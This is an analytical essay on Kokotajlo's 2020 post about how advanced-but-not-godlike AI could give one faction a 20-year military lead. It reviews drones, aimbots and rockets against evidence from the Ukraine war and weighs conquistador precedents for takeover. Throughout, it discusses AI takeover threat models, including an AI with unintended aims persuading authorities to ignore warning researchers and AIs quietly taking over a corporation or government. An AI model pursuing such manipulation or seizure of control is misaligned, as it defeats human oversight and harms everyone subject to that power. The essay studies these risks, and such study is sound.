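# Daniel Kokotajlo's "What a 20-year-lead in military tech might look like"

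## What the post argues and where it came from

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What a 20-year-lead in military tech might look like" on 29 July 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. Most of the post is an annotated list of technologies he thought likely to matter in a conventional war (one between organised armed forces, without nuclear weapons) around 2040. The list ranges from better command and control (how a force observes, decides, communicates and directs its units) to self-aiming guns, drone swarms and large reusable rockets. In two short paragraphs near the top, he argues that the list matters to a forum concerned with AI because AI well short of "godlike" could probably produce these weapons quickly, and if one side got them early, its technological lead might let a small group take over the world.

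Kokotajlo later worked as a researcher at OpenAI and is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, which writes long, detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. He and many co-authors wrote "AI 2040", which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes as a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

The debate he joined in 2020 already used the term *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", as quoted by a commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. Kokotajlo points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that someone with a DSA might be too cautious or too ethical to try to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

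*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it. In a fast takeoff this happens suddenly. In a soft or slow takeoff growth is continuous and many projects share in it, roughly "the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster", a comparison Kokotajlo took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano also has a measurable definition, by which takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Kokotajlo came to dislike that measure, and in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) he proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that small failures give warning of large ones, people are alarmed, AI systems differ from one another, progress happens in many places, and the world has already become rather strange by the time it matters.

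### The view it opposes

Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple picture of how an AI takeover would have to work. In this picture, a very capable AI starts out in some lab with little money and no army. To take over the world, it would need more strength than everyone else combined, and only godlike intelligence or technology, such as swarms of nanobots, could get it there from such a small start. Kokotajlo had heard versions of this from Grace and Christiano, among others. In their version, an entity that doesn't start out as large as China or the United States has to grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while, and they thought it more likely that many groups would share in any explosion of machine intelligence.

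The arithmetic behind the view is plausible. Members of Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this was far too high, because a group might only need to overpower the world's main armies or steal wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that if one firm became economically dominant, others would more likely seize its assets by force than let it plunder theirs. He allowed for an exception if capabilities jumped quickly and surprised the world.

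### A question about taking over the world

Kokotajlo replied to all this with the example of the conquistadors, who brought down far larger states with an edge that was real but nowhere near godlike. He made the case on 28 June 2020 in an online session of "lightning talks". In *Sunday June 28*, the organisers had announced talks of three to five minutes each, followed by discussion. The transcript, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, includes the exchange that led to the weapons list.

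John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, asked which technologies would give the most for the effort if someone were hypothetically planning to use technology to take over the world. Kokotajlo began to say that an AI takeover would mostly not be military, but Wentworth pointed out that he hadn't asked about AI takeover. Kokotajlo then said he had a list of technologies that might be modern equivalents of the Spaniards' armour, and that he might draft a blog post about them. He considered the armour "similar but better" than what the Aztecs had, and thought AI that designed somewhat better guns, armour and coordination tools could similarly give a large military advantage without inventing anything fundamentally new. When Ben Pace, who was running the questions, pressed for an example, Kokotajlo described a rifle with a camera and a computer that fires only when the bullet would hit.

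The post followed a month later. It is mostly about weapons because Wentworth had asked about them, and it gives AI as the reason for putting the list on LessWrong. Kokotajlo writes in the post that someone had requested the list, and that it is also relevant to "a point I want to make later about AI".

He doesn't seem to have made that point in a separate post. His sequence on the subject, *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, contains eight posts but not the weapons list. He comes closest to the promised argument in *Against GDP as a metric*, from 29 December 2020, where he writes that nobody needs a large technological advantage to take over the world, because a conqueror can start small and scale up. His main subject there is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, possibly well before any takeover. He argues that a war or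 a political coup could bring this about before AI visibly affects economic growth.

### The argument in five premises

In the post, a *20-year lead* means having technology that human engineers would need about 20 more years to reach at their usual pace. Kokotajlo uses *advanced-but-not-godlike AI* to mean AI that greatly speeds up the design of technology but invents nothing those engineers couldn't have invented in the same 20 years. He doesn't number the steps of his argument, so the division into five premises below is a reconstruction.

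1. Human engineers could build the listed technologies in about 20 years.
2. Advanced-but-not-godlike AI could deliver them much sooner.
3. One faction would have them before others copied or countered them.
4. Forces equipped with them would defeat present-day forces.
5. The winner could turn victory into control, even if the winner is a small group.

The conclusion depends on all five claims, but Kokotajlo spends nearly the whole post describing the weapons and what they would do to an opponent who lacked them. He gives only a few sentences to the claims about AI and about one faction's head start, and his only support for the step from victory to control is the phrase "conquistador-style".

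Kokotajlo describes two ways a 20-year lead could arise. In the first, one corporation or nation gets AI that vastly speeds up design while everyone else continues at the human pace. If, for illustration, the AI made engineering 20 times faster, then after one calendar year the leader would have done 20 years of work and its rivals one. In the second, AI is everywhere, but one faction's systems are the equivalent of 20 human years ahead. If every faction works at that same twentyfold pace, a head start of one calendar year is enough.

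The second version fits a soft takeoff, and it gives the argument some force even for people who don't believe that a single lab will leap ahead of the world. But Kokotajlo skips a step. A faction whose AI is 20 years ahead doesn't yet have weapons that are 20 years ahead, and it has to design, build and field them before the others catch up.

### What Kokotajlo did not claim

Kokotajlo says that readers who distrust the list because he has no official expertise are "probably right". Three people with relevant expertise had looked at a draft, but he guesses that if he became an expert himself, he would delete a third of the items and add about as many new ones. This weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because the argument depends on 20 years of progress adding up to a large advantage, and much less on which 20 or so inventions produce it. He is fairly confident that the military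 advantage would be "extremely large", but says only that it is "possibly enough" for world takeover.

His bigger reservation, given in a parenthesis, is that he thought AI takeover probable but "persuasion/politics/ideology is by far the most likely method", with war a distant second. Some of his reasons appear in *Against GDP as a metric*. A single very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to transform an economy, but it could control a political faction from behind the scenes. An AI with aims its makers never intended might only have to convince the authorities to keep ignoring the few researchers warning about it, without conquering anybody. That could be easy if many important people already thought those researchers paranoid.

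None of this assumed that propaganda would be irresistible. In *Persuasion Tools*, a follow-up from that November, Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasion technology to improve slowly, along with defences against it, and people's collective reasoning to get worse, but not massively.

In both of the post's scenarios, humans (a corporation, a nation, a faction) hold the lead and AI does their engineering, so the post is not about machines turning on people. Kokotajlo did think the line could blur. In a much later comment on Grace's 2014 post, he suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which an AI advises one faction on strategy and somehow ends up in charge. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he adds that when he imagines a corporation taking over the US government, he usually imagines that its own AIs have already taken over the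 corporation. Whether humans or AIs are really in command matters little to whether the drones work, but it matters a great deal to what happens afterwards.

### Could AI deliver the weapons early?

In the comments, one admiring reader thought that almost everything on the list was only a few years of development away, or perhaps 20 if nobody made a serious effort. Kokotajlo replied with a guess that it would take 5 to 10 years with Elon Musk in charge and a hundred billion dollars, and less than one year with advanced-but-not-godlike AI. He did not explain how he arrived at these predictions.

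The Musk figure complicates the rest of the argument. If money and urgency alone could turn 20 years into 5, then a good part of the "20-year lead" is a lead in effort rather than knowledge. That makes the AI's job easier, but it also means that a rich and frightened rival without such an AI could close the gap in 5 to 10 years.

Another commenter asked, half joking, how an AI ten times as smart and innovative as Musk could fail to be godlike. The commenter then objected seriously that an AI able to advance weapons that much could surely bootstrap itself to superintelligence. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining an AI *less* smart and innovative than Musk. He noted that Musk has one brain, which works perhaps eighteen hours a day, and that other people do the vast majority of the thinking in his companies. He argued that an AI that thought about as well as a pretty good engineer, but significantly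 faster and in many cheap copies, could outpace all of them.

This answers the joke well but only half answers the objection. Thousands of fast, decent engineers could speed up weapons design without being geniuses, but they could also speed up AI research, and whoever owns them will be strongly tempted to use them for that. The stage of advanced-but-not-godlike AI might then be short. If it lasts a year or two, a faction could still build the weapons, provided it spends that time on them. If it lasts a few months, the 20-year gap is probably the wrong thing to worry about, because something much stronger than the post describes would arrive before the factories were ready.

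Others have since taken up the idea that AI could compress technological history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. In a paper on international security, OpenAI asks readers to consider a world in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Navies would then face "a century of military science occurring every decade", and missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find, might not stay hidden for their planned service lives. At that rate, a 20-year gap would open in two years. The tenfold figure is a planning assumption, though, not evidence that the speed-up will happen.

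How much AI could shorten a military programme depends largely on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest goes at its old pace. A programme of *T* years then takes *T*(1 − *p*) + *Tp*/*s* years. The first term stays the same however large *s* becomes, so 20 years of work can be finished in under a year only if less than a twentieth of it is work that AI can't speed up, such as building factories, flight-testing prototypes and training crews. For Musk's 5 years, the limit is a fifth. Kokotajlo himself argues that AI will be slow to show up in economic growth because new products need testing and new factories. Similar delays would apply to drones, which also have to be made in factories.

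By late 2026, AI agents are close to Kokotajlo's description in one part of engineering, software. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams of copies. In mathematics, they have proved results that people had tried to prove for decades. In both fields, a computer can easily check much of the work. Agents are less reliable in open-ended research, where someone has to decide what is worth trying and whether a promising result is real. Physical engineering also requires prototypes, suppliers and test ranges, and running more agents doesn't shorten the time metal takes to fatigue in a test.

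So the claim that AI could deliver the list early is more plausible for some items than for others. Kokotajlo thought that advances in command and control would matter more than everything else on the list combined, and much of command and control is software for merging data from many sensors, spotting unusual patterns, and breaking into the enemy's networks. AI agents are already strongest at software, although somebody still has to build the sensors and launch the satellites.

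## The technologies on the list and how they have fared since 2020

Kokotajlo ranks command and control first because guided weapons can destroy almost anything once the attacker knows where it is, so the side that finds the other first usually wins. Sensors collect far more data than human analysts can read, so he expects software to analyse it and make some of the decisions. An army without these tools would fire missiles at places the enemy had already left, and march into ambushes. Enemy aircraft would get through gaps in its air defences, and hackers might shut down its systems at a critical moment.

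Parts of this exist. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of the *Economist*, told Schneider in the interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that American commands have helped Ukraine with systems that combine Russian phone records, satellite radar images and other signals into one picture of the battlefield. Ukraine also has its own system, Delta, in which units log their drone strikes on video. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, describes how units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and jamming equipment.

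In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, the Brookings Institution defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon worries about the downside of this. He thinks modern armies carelessly built weak points into everything they computerised, and he cites a 2017 Pentagon advisory report in which virtually no major American weapon could be confirmed as secure against cyberattack. So an army with better networks also has more to lose when they fail. Kokotajlo could fairly answer that he counts cyber skill as part of command and control, and that a side with a real lead would find the weak points first. But no two advanced militaries have tested this against each other at full scale.

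He puts persuasion tools under the same heading. Personalised propaganda might turn a captured enemy leader, keep one's own troops loyal, and help suppress an insurgency. One commenter imagined AI sending soldiers messages about infidelity or a death at home. Propaganda has been widespread in the wars since 2020, but it's hard to identify a battle that it decided.

### Aimbots

The rifle that fires only when the bullet would hit is the simplest of the post's *aimbots*, guns that aim or fire by computer. Kokotajlo bases his case for aimbots on how infantry fight. Soldiers fire most of their bullets in the enemy's general direction as suppressing fire, which keeps the enemy's heads down while other soldiers move up. A side wins the firefight when it has pinned the other down and can still move.

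Soldiers with aimbots could hold their rifles round a corner, watch through a screen, and wait. Their opponents would lose a few men before they understood what was happening, and would then stay down even if they outnumbered the attackers. Looking out would be so dangerous that they might stay down even after the attackers had left. The attackers would have used very little ammunition. If both sides had aimbots, Kokotajlo adds, the fight would be much more even.

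A few months after he posted this, assassins apparently used a computer-aided gun to kill an Iranian nuclear scientist, and he added a note about it to the post. Several armies have since bought computerised rifle sights, largely for shooting at small drones. But the aimbot rifle hasn't transformed infantry combat, partly because drones now do much of the pinning down of soldiers in Ukraine. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* relays a guess by Russian military bloggers that soldiers who reach the worst stretches of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes on average.

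Computer aiming has mattered more in drones. Joshi reports that average Ukrainian pilots hit with perhaps 15 to 20% of their drones and the best with 70 to 75%. Drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres hit more than 80% of the time, after about half an hour's training for the operator. The last figure comes from his contact with the organisations building the systems, so it may be too favourable. Kokotajlo predicted that aimbots would reduce the training a recruit needs, which seems to have happened, but with a different weapon from the one he expected.

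### Drone swarms

Kokotajlo prices a small exploding drone at $10,000. An army could buy 1,000 of them for the price of a $10 million tank, or 200 for the price of a $2 million cruise missile. He imagined swarms of this size destroying everything in their path until their batteries ran out. Each infantry soldier might shoot down one drone before the rest arrived. Hiding would help, but the drones could land and wait, and soldiers in hiding aren't contributing to the battle.

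His price was conservative, as he said. He later noted that Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles, cost under $1,000, so the price of one tank buys more than 10,000. O'Hanlon had already priced quadcopters with a range of about a kilometre in the hundreds of dollars. In battle, the price of a hit matters more. At Joshi's hit rate of 15 to 20%, an average pilot uses five to seven drones per hit, which cost roughly $5,000 to $6,700. Even if a tank takes several hits to destroy, the drones cost far less than the tank.

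In comments on his post, Kokotajlo recorded reports that drones were causing about 70% of casualties in Ukraine. The share was about the same in September 2026. Rushton gives Ukrainian official figures of 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or put permanently out of action that month, 32,739 of them by drones. These figures come from one side of the war, and from units that earn equipment by reporting hits, though the units must supply video. In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Thomas (2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%. Both percentages can be right, because one is a share of casualties and the other a share of strikes.

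Still, most of these drones each have their own pilot, whereas a true swarm would coordinate itself. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who took part in the same interview as Joshi, thinks armies may have good reason not to want that, because drones in a swarm have to exchange signals that an enemy can jam or hack. One person might instead oversee 50 drones, each finding its own way over the last two kilometres without communicating with the others, which would provide most of the numbers Kokotajlo envisioned but little of the coordination.

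### Could guns stop a swarm?

Kokotajlo guessed that an automated gun would shoot down about ten drones before the rest destroyed it, or perhaps only one in dense terrain. A commenter thought that a gun like those that defend warships against missiles could easily shoot down 1,000, depending on the terrain. Kokotajlo conceded that a gun with two miles of clear view could probably shoot down far more than ten. He had been picturing drones that flew down city streets and came into view only a few seconds before impact.

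The number of drones a gun can destroy depends heavily on how far away it detects them. If it destroys *r* drones a second, detects them at distance *d*, and they approach at speed *v*, it destroys about *rd*/*v* of them before they arrive. At one kill a second, against drones flying at 100 kilometres an hour (28 metres a second), a gun that detects them two miles away has nearly two minutes and destroys about 115. If it detects them 80 metres away, it has three seconds and destroys three. Stopping all 1,000 would take about nine such guns even on open ground, so the commenter's claim holds only if the gun is very fast and the field is flat.

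Another commenter argued that fixed guns would always be cheaper or more powerful than flying ones, so a swarm that attacked an area with defences of equal cost was "doomed to failure". Kokotajlo agreed that defence is more cost-efficient, but pointed out that attackers can concentrate against defenders who have to spread out because they can't move. If a defender divides its guns equally among ten sites, an attacker with the same budget can send everything against one site and face only a tenth of the guns. Each dollar spent on guns then has to match ten dollars spent on drones. A third commenter sided with the attacker because hitting a small drone is like hitting a bullet with another bullet.

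Mobile defenders weaken Kokotajlo's point about spreading out. The commenter who favoured fixed guns also proposed friendly drones that could rush to wherever they were needed, and Ukraine now uses large numbers of cheap interceptor drones against Russia's long-range attack drones. In December 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, and he called the 20% that still got through "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). This is roughly what O'Hanlon expected. He thought defences would improve but some drones would survive almost any of them.

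At the front in Ukraine, drones have mostly helped defenders by making it very hard for either side to advance, whereas in the post, swarms sweep forward through the enemy. Rushton describes a "kill zone" 20 kilometres deep, in which Russia has largely stopped using tanks for assaults because much cheaper drones would quickly find and hit them.

### Larger drones, ground robots and boats

Kokotajlo also wanted thousands of large drones, enough to turn an air raid into an "air occupation". They would exchange missiles with the defenders, suffer heavy losses, and then circle over a paralysed country. Buying 10,000 Predators a year at $4 million each would cost $40 billion. He thought the Pentagon could "easily" afford this, but $40 billion was more than a quarter of its spending on all equipment in 2020, and the figure excludes missiles, ground stations and staff. Nobody has built such a fleet.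 Large drones have also proved easy to shoot down, and the Houthis in Yemen have downed American Reapers worth about $30 million each. Russia instead sends hundreds of cheaper, one-way attack drones.

*Minitanks* are automated guns on wheels. They would carry more armour and firepower than drones of the same cost, and would be used where human soldiers are too few or too valuable. Ground robots are now in use, but mainly to carry supplies near the front, where ordinary lorries can no longer survive. Ukraine's robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and Farrell (2026) notes in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that the vast majority were supply runs. Some robots do attack, but the post's remark that machines could take over much of an army's transport work describes today's ground robots better than its account of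 minitanks does.

The post predicts swarms of small submarines that would blockade coasts and ruin trade. Kokotajlo later observed that Ukraine's sea drones had more or less driven Russia's Black Sea Fleet into hiding, even though they were exploding speedboats, some with anti-aircraft missiles, and weren't underwater yet. Ukraine had almost no navy, so this is about as close as the war comes to one side having a weapon the other couldn't counter. In December 2025 Ukraine said it had hit a Russian submarine in port with an underwater drone, which Russia denied. Underwater swarms may take longer to arrive, because radio barely travels through water.

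The *balloon bomb* revives a Japanese weapon of the Second World War. Japan sent about 10,000 balloons towards the United States, but they did very little damage because Japan couldn't steer them. Kokotajlo reasoned that modern balloons can be steered by changing height, that their bombs could glide some 70 miles to a target, and that shooting them down might cost more than making them. In 2023 the United States used a missile worth about $400,000 on one unarmed Chinese balloon. No country has launched armed balloons on anything like the scale he had in mind.

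Kokotajlo did much better with *drone carriers*, civilian trucks full of drones that would do to tanks what aircraft carriers did to battleships. They would be cheap and could pass as ordinary traffic. In June 2025, Ukraine launched more than a hundred drones from trucks deep inside Russia and hit strategic bombers at their bases. O'Hanlon had also warned about small drones attacking parked aircraft. However, an intelligence service spent a long time planning the operation, and it relied on surprise that would be hard to repeat.

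### Rockets

Kokotajlo hoped that rockets like SpaceX's Starship would put cargo into orbit for a tenth, or possibly a hundredth, of the old price. The side that had them could replace its own satellites and destroy the enemy's, although he admitted that enough debris might make low orbits useless to everyone. But O'Hanlon thought a net saving of 25% was a realistic goal for reusable rockets.

More speculatively, Kokotajlo suggested that rockets could carry troops and drones into battle. A Starship can lift 100 tons, and he imagined using 50 of those tons for 50,000 drones. That allows one kilogram per drone, including the battery, the explosive and whatever holds the drones in place during the flight, so many of them would be small and short-ranged. He thought they could paralyse a small city. Rockets might also land at every large airport at once, with at most twenty minutes' warning, and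 the threat alone would force the enemy to guard its whole interior. This burden is worse for large countries, because doubling a country's length and width doubles its border but quadruples its area. He noted that the defender might mistake such an attack for a nuclear one.

Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that on the next flight the spacecraft released 26 satellites and returned on 14 November to the launch site, where the tower caught it with mechanical arms. The booster came down in the sea. The satellite half of Kokotajlo's idea has therefore made good progress, though two successful orbital flights don't establish what a launch will cost. The assault half is further off, because an enemy airport has no tower to catch the rocket, so it would need legs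 or would have to release its drones in the air.

Kokotajlo later cited the battle of Antonov Airport as an example of why airfields matter. Russian troops landed there by helicopter on the first day of the 2022 invasion, hoping to open the way for reinforcements by air, but Ukrainian resistance stopped the reinforcements from landing.

### Printers, lasers and exoskeletons

The post suggests that 3D printers could make spare parts, supply insurgents or a country whose factories the enemy has bombed, and let an army change its weapons very fast. As an example of the last use, Kokotajlo imagines an enemy that hangs up nets to stop drones. The other side tests 1,000 net-cutter designs within five hours and prints a million cutters by the next morning.

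Russia and Ukraine now cover supply roads with tunnels of anti-drone netting that run for kilometres, and Kokotajlo has noted many reports of printed drone parts. Printing a million cutters by morning is still a fantasy. O'Hanlon expected printing to cut an army's supply needs by 10 to 20%, not 50 to 75%, because troops still need fuel, food and water. His estimate covers only tonnage, and Kokotajlo's stronger point is that printing would let an army adapt faster, though it would also help the side trying to catch up.

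Kokotajlo doubted that lasers would ever beat ordinary guns and missiles, even for shooting down drones. O'Hanlon was more hopeful, but noted that lasers have a short range, can destroy only a limited number of targets per minute, and have trouble with bad weather. Israel received its first operational Iron Beam laser in December 2025, but lasers haven't replaced guns and missiles. Kokotajlo expected robots to make armoured exoskeletons obsolete before anyone finished developing one. O'Hanlon thought exoskeletons might increase the power of a limb by 25% or more, but wouldn't make anyone superhuman. Robots are already carrying supplies to Ukraine's front lines, which fits Kokotajlo's guess.

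### What the list left out

One commenter was surprised that the post cited none of the expert work on future war, such as the RAND Corporation's, and said it had missed several heavily discussed issues. Kokotajlo replied that the post "isn't research, just a dump of my thoughts". He agreed that he should have covered *area denial*, weapons that keep an enemy out of a region, and said he had considered mentioning jamming and didn't know why he hadn't. He thought other suggestions, such as the declining value of land war compared with economic damage, were outside the scope of a post about what a technological lead would look like.

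Leaving jamming off the list was a serious omission, because it explains much of why ordinary pilots miss, why drone-makers have turned to self-guidance, and perhaps why the swarms haven't come. By 2020, O'Hanlon had already reported that Pentagon research documents ranked electronic warfare among the most rapidly changing threats. Weather matters too. When Russia attacked under fog on 13 November 2026, the number of soldiers Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting fell to 437, from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. One day's drop could have other causes, but even an army without modern drones can wait for fog before attacking.

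### Forecasts and their record

A commenter objected more generally that the list closely resembled forecasts made in 2000 for the military of 2020, that little had changed in those years, and that even less would change by 2040. Many past forecasts had been bad. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* called the Pentagon's own blueprint from 2000 "a joke, one the military played on itself". Kokotajlo suggested that such forecasts might be right about what was possible but wrong about how long it would take.

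O'Hanlon's record is a better test, because he made his forecasts in 2000 and reviewed them himself in 2018. He sorted 29 kinds of military technology by how fast they would advance, and expected revolutionary change in only two, computer hardware and software. In his review, he thought he should have added robotics, and that none of the other 26 had changed that much. This supports the sceptical commenter's view of the years up to 2020. But using the same method, O'Hanlon expected more change between 2020 and 2040 than in the previous two decades, led by robotics and AI, with reusable rockets, lasers and unmanned submarines as possible additions. Six years into that period, developments in small drones support his forecast.

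He also found that it is easier to forecast machines than how armies will use them. Horowitz makes the same point about AI, arguing that governments don't automatically adopt technical breakthroughs. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's fourth premise, that forces with the new weapons would defeat present-day forces. Russia and Ukraine learned to use drones through years of fighting. A faction whose AI had just produced 20 years of inventions would lack that practice, and might waste its first battles learning what works.

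### One side or both

The war in Ukraine is strong evidence for the first premise, that human engineers could build much of the list within 20 years. It's much weaker evidence for the fourth, because both armies have drones, jammers and nets, and both copy what works. The war shows that the weapons kill, but not what they would do to an army that had none.

A one-sided advantage in drones could still be large, because the deadlock arose with both armies using them. If only one army could make a 20-kilometre strip deadly, it could bring up tanks and supplies while its opponent could not. On the other hand, some of the best defences against drones, such as nets and shotguns, need no advanced technology. Rushton's figures also work out to about 1,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded by drones every day for ten months, yet the Russian army kept attacking.

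Two other recent wars come closer to a one-sided test of these technologies. In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence in Nagorno-Karabakh, and won in 44 days. It also had a larger and richer army, so drones were not the only reason it won. In June 2025, Israel used excellent intelligence and drones it had smuggled into Iran to break through Iran's air defences, and bombed the country for 12 days without losing a crewed aircraft. Iran's position closely resembled the post's description of an enemy "swinging blind punches", although Iran kept firing missiles at Israel until the ceasefire. Both cases support the claim that a lead in these technologies can win battles quickly. But Azerbaijan and Israel were established states with trained armies, and neither was trying to conquer a larger opponent with a small force.

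## Whether winning battles would give a small group control

In the early sixteenth century, a few small forces conquered much larger opponents, and Kokotajlo's phrase "conquistador-style" refers to these precedents. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three of them: Hernán Cortés took the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro took the even larger Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could shut others out of the trade there.

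Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The city then rose against the Spaniards. They fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter with the Tlaxcalans, who also resented the Aztecs.

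At the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his force.

In his lightning talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A modest advantage wins the first battle, which attracts allies who help win the next. Suppose a force can beat an army *k* times its size, and a share *r* of the losers then joins it. If it always fights the largest army it can beat, each victory multiplies its size by 1 + *rk*. With *k* = 5 and *r* = 1/5, it doubles with each victory, so 500 men become 128,000 after eight. If nobody joins, it stays at 500 and can never beat more than 2,500 at once. This calculation overstates the conqueror's growth, because the new allies don't have his weapons and *k* should fall as they join. By 1521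 Cortés needed an army roughly the size of the enemy's.

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training could have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Spaniards also had strategic and diplomatic cunning, learned from earlier conquests. This is a problem for an argument based on a list of weapons. Likewise, a faction with drones from 20 years ahead would still have to persuade people to join it. Perhaps its AI could help with that, which would fit Kokotajlo's view that persuasion is the more likely route to an AI takeover.

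### Disease and disarray

Several readers objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests in the Americas succeeded. Matthew Barnett, the most persistent of them, pointed out that smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. He also noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. He attributed the delay to disease, because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans died of the local ones.

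Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, that would only change the lesson from "a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size" to "1,000 times its size". Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and may barely function. Kokotajlo answered that the first epidemics had probably killed closer to half, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans.

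Disease played no part in Afonso's success, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and he was trying to take ports rather than empires. Holding a fortified harbour is much easier than governing millions of people, so his case is good evidence that a small group can win battles but weak evidence that it could then control a large population.

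For a while Kokotajlo conceded that some disarray was a background condition, adding to his post that the lesson held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He argued that this did little to weaken his case because civil wars and ordinary wars are common. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he set out to record his predictions about the role of disease before reading the histories. After reading three long books, he withdrew the concession. He had earlier recommended that somebody without "a dog in this fight" do the reading, but he had a stake in the answer himself.

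The order of events supports Kokotajlo on how Cortés gained his allies, but disease probably mattered more after the alliances had formed. The Spaniards broke their treaties with those allies and took over the whole region, and a later commenter argued that this was easy because both allies and enemies were dying in enormous numbers. In Peru, where Pizarro had started with 168 soldiers, a puppet emperor escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spanish didn't fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. A modern conqueror's allies would presumably survive and expect their share.

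### Who would enforce the result?

John Wentworth, whose question had prompted the weapons list, raised the problem of control in the comments, though he warned that he was "just armchair speculating". He wrote that war is combat between groups, and that people who write about it concentrate on the combat. But an enemy is a collection of people with different aims, who may or may not coordinate well. He therefore thought anyone planning a war should ask who will make each of those people do what the winner wants once it is over. He saw three possible answers.

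The winner can destroy the enemy's ability to fight without killing everyone. This is sometimes enough, especially for a defender. But the conditions that produced the enemy will probably persist, so the winner may have to fight again every so often.

The winner can also use the enemy's own government to enforce the terms. That government can surrender and make its people comply, or the winner can replace its leaders and keep the rest of the government in place, as in a coup. Either way, the winner has to protect the enemy's government during the war, including its legitimacy and its ability to enforce orders.

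Otherwise the winner must build a new government. In that case nobody can surrender on everyone's behalf, so the winner has to overcome small groups, or even individuals, one at a time. It must announce rules, enforce them and eventually build a state.

Wentworth thought that Western countries had been left with the last of these tasks for the past half century, because they didn't want to kill everyone and their opponents had no central leadership they wanted to keep. In such wars, he argued, personalised propaganda and near-total surveillance would help enormously, while aimbots and battle robots would do little except look intimidating.

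Another commenter replied that this was true only if all future wars were lopsided, and that the United States wasn't spending billions on stealth aircraft to fight the Taliban. Someone else answered that the United States bought them partly to deter a war between equals and partly to funnel money to friends. Kokotajlo found the three-way division insightful, but thought it "too quick" to say that all modern war was state-building. He thought a negotiated surrender was still possible and wouldn't rule out destruction, especially in "crazy future AI scenarios".

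Kokotajlo is right that a war between states can end with one government giving orders to another. For a small group, this outcome would take by far the least effort, because the police, tax offices and courts already exist. Cortés and Pizarro both tried it by ruling through captive emperors, but neither arrangement lasted, because the emperors' subjects could see who was holding the emperors. Some of the attacks Kokotajlo describes would also make this kind of rule harder. A force that destroys communications across a country and seizes its power stations may win sooner, but it will have fewer working institutions to rule through.

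### Earlier wars with large technological leads

One commenter asked how large technological leads were in past wars. His impression was that the lead was more than 20 years for the United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Italy in both of its wars against Ethiopia. The side with the lead lost several of these wars.

Kokotajlo doubted that measuring the technology gap in years was useful for Vietnam and Afghanistan. He said the insurgents were behind in most areas but "totally up to date" in some of the most important ones, because an advanced superpower had armed them. They were also fighting more for popular support than to destroy the enemy. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a lead wins conventional battles, but it is closer to a concession on whether winning them would give a small group control. A group trying to take over the world would also face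 rivals with strong reasons to arm its opponents.

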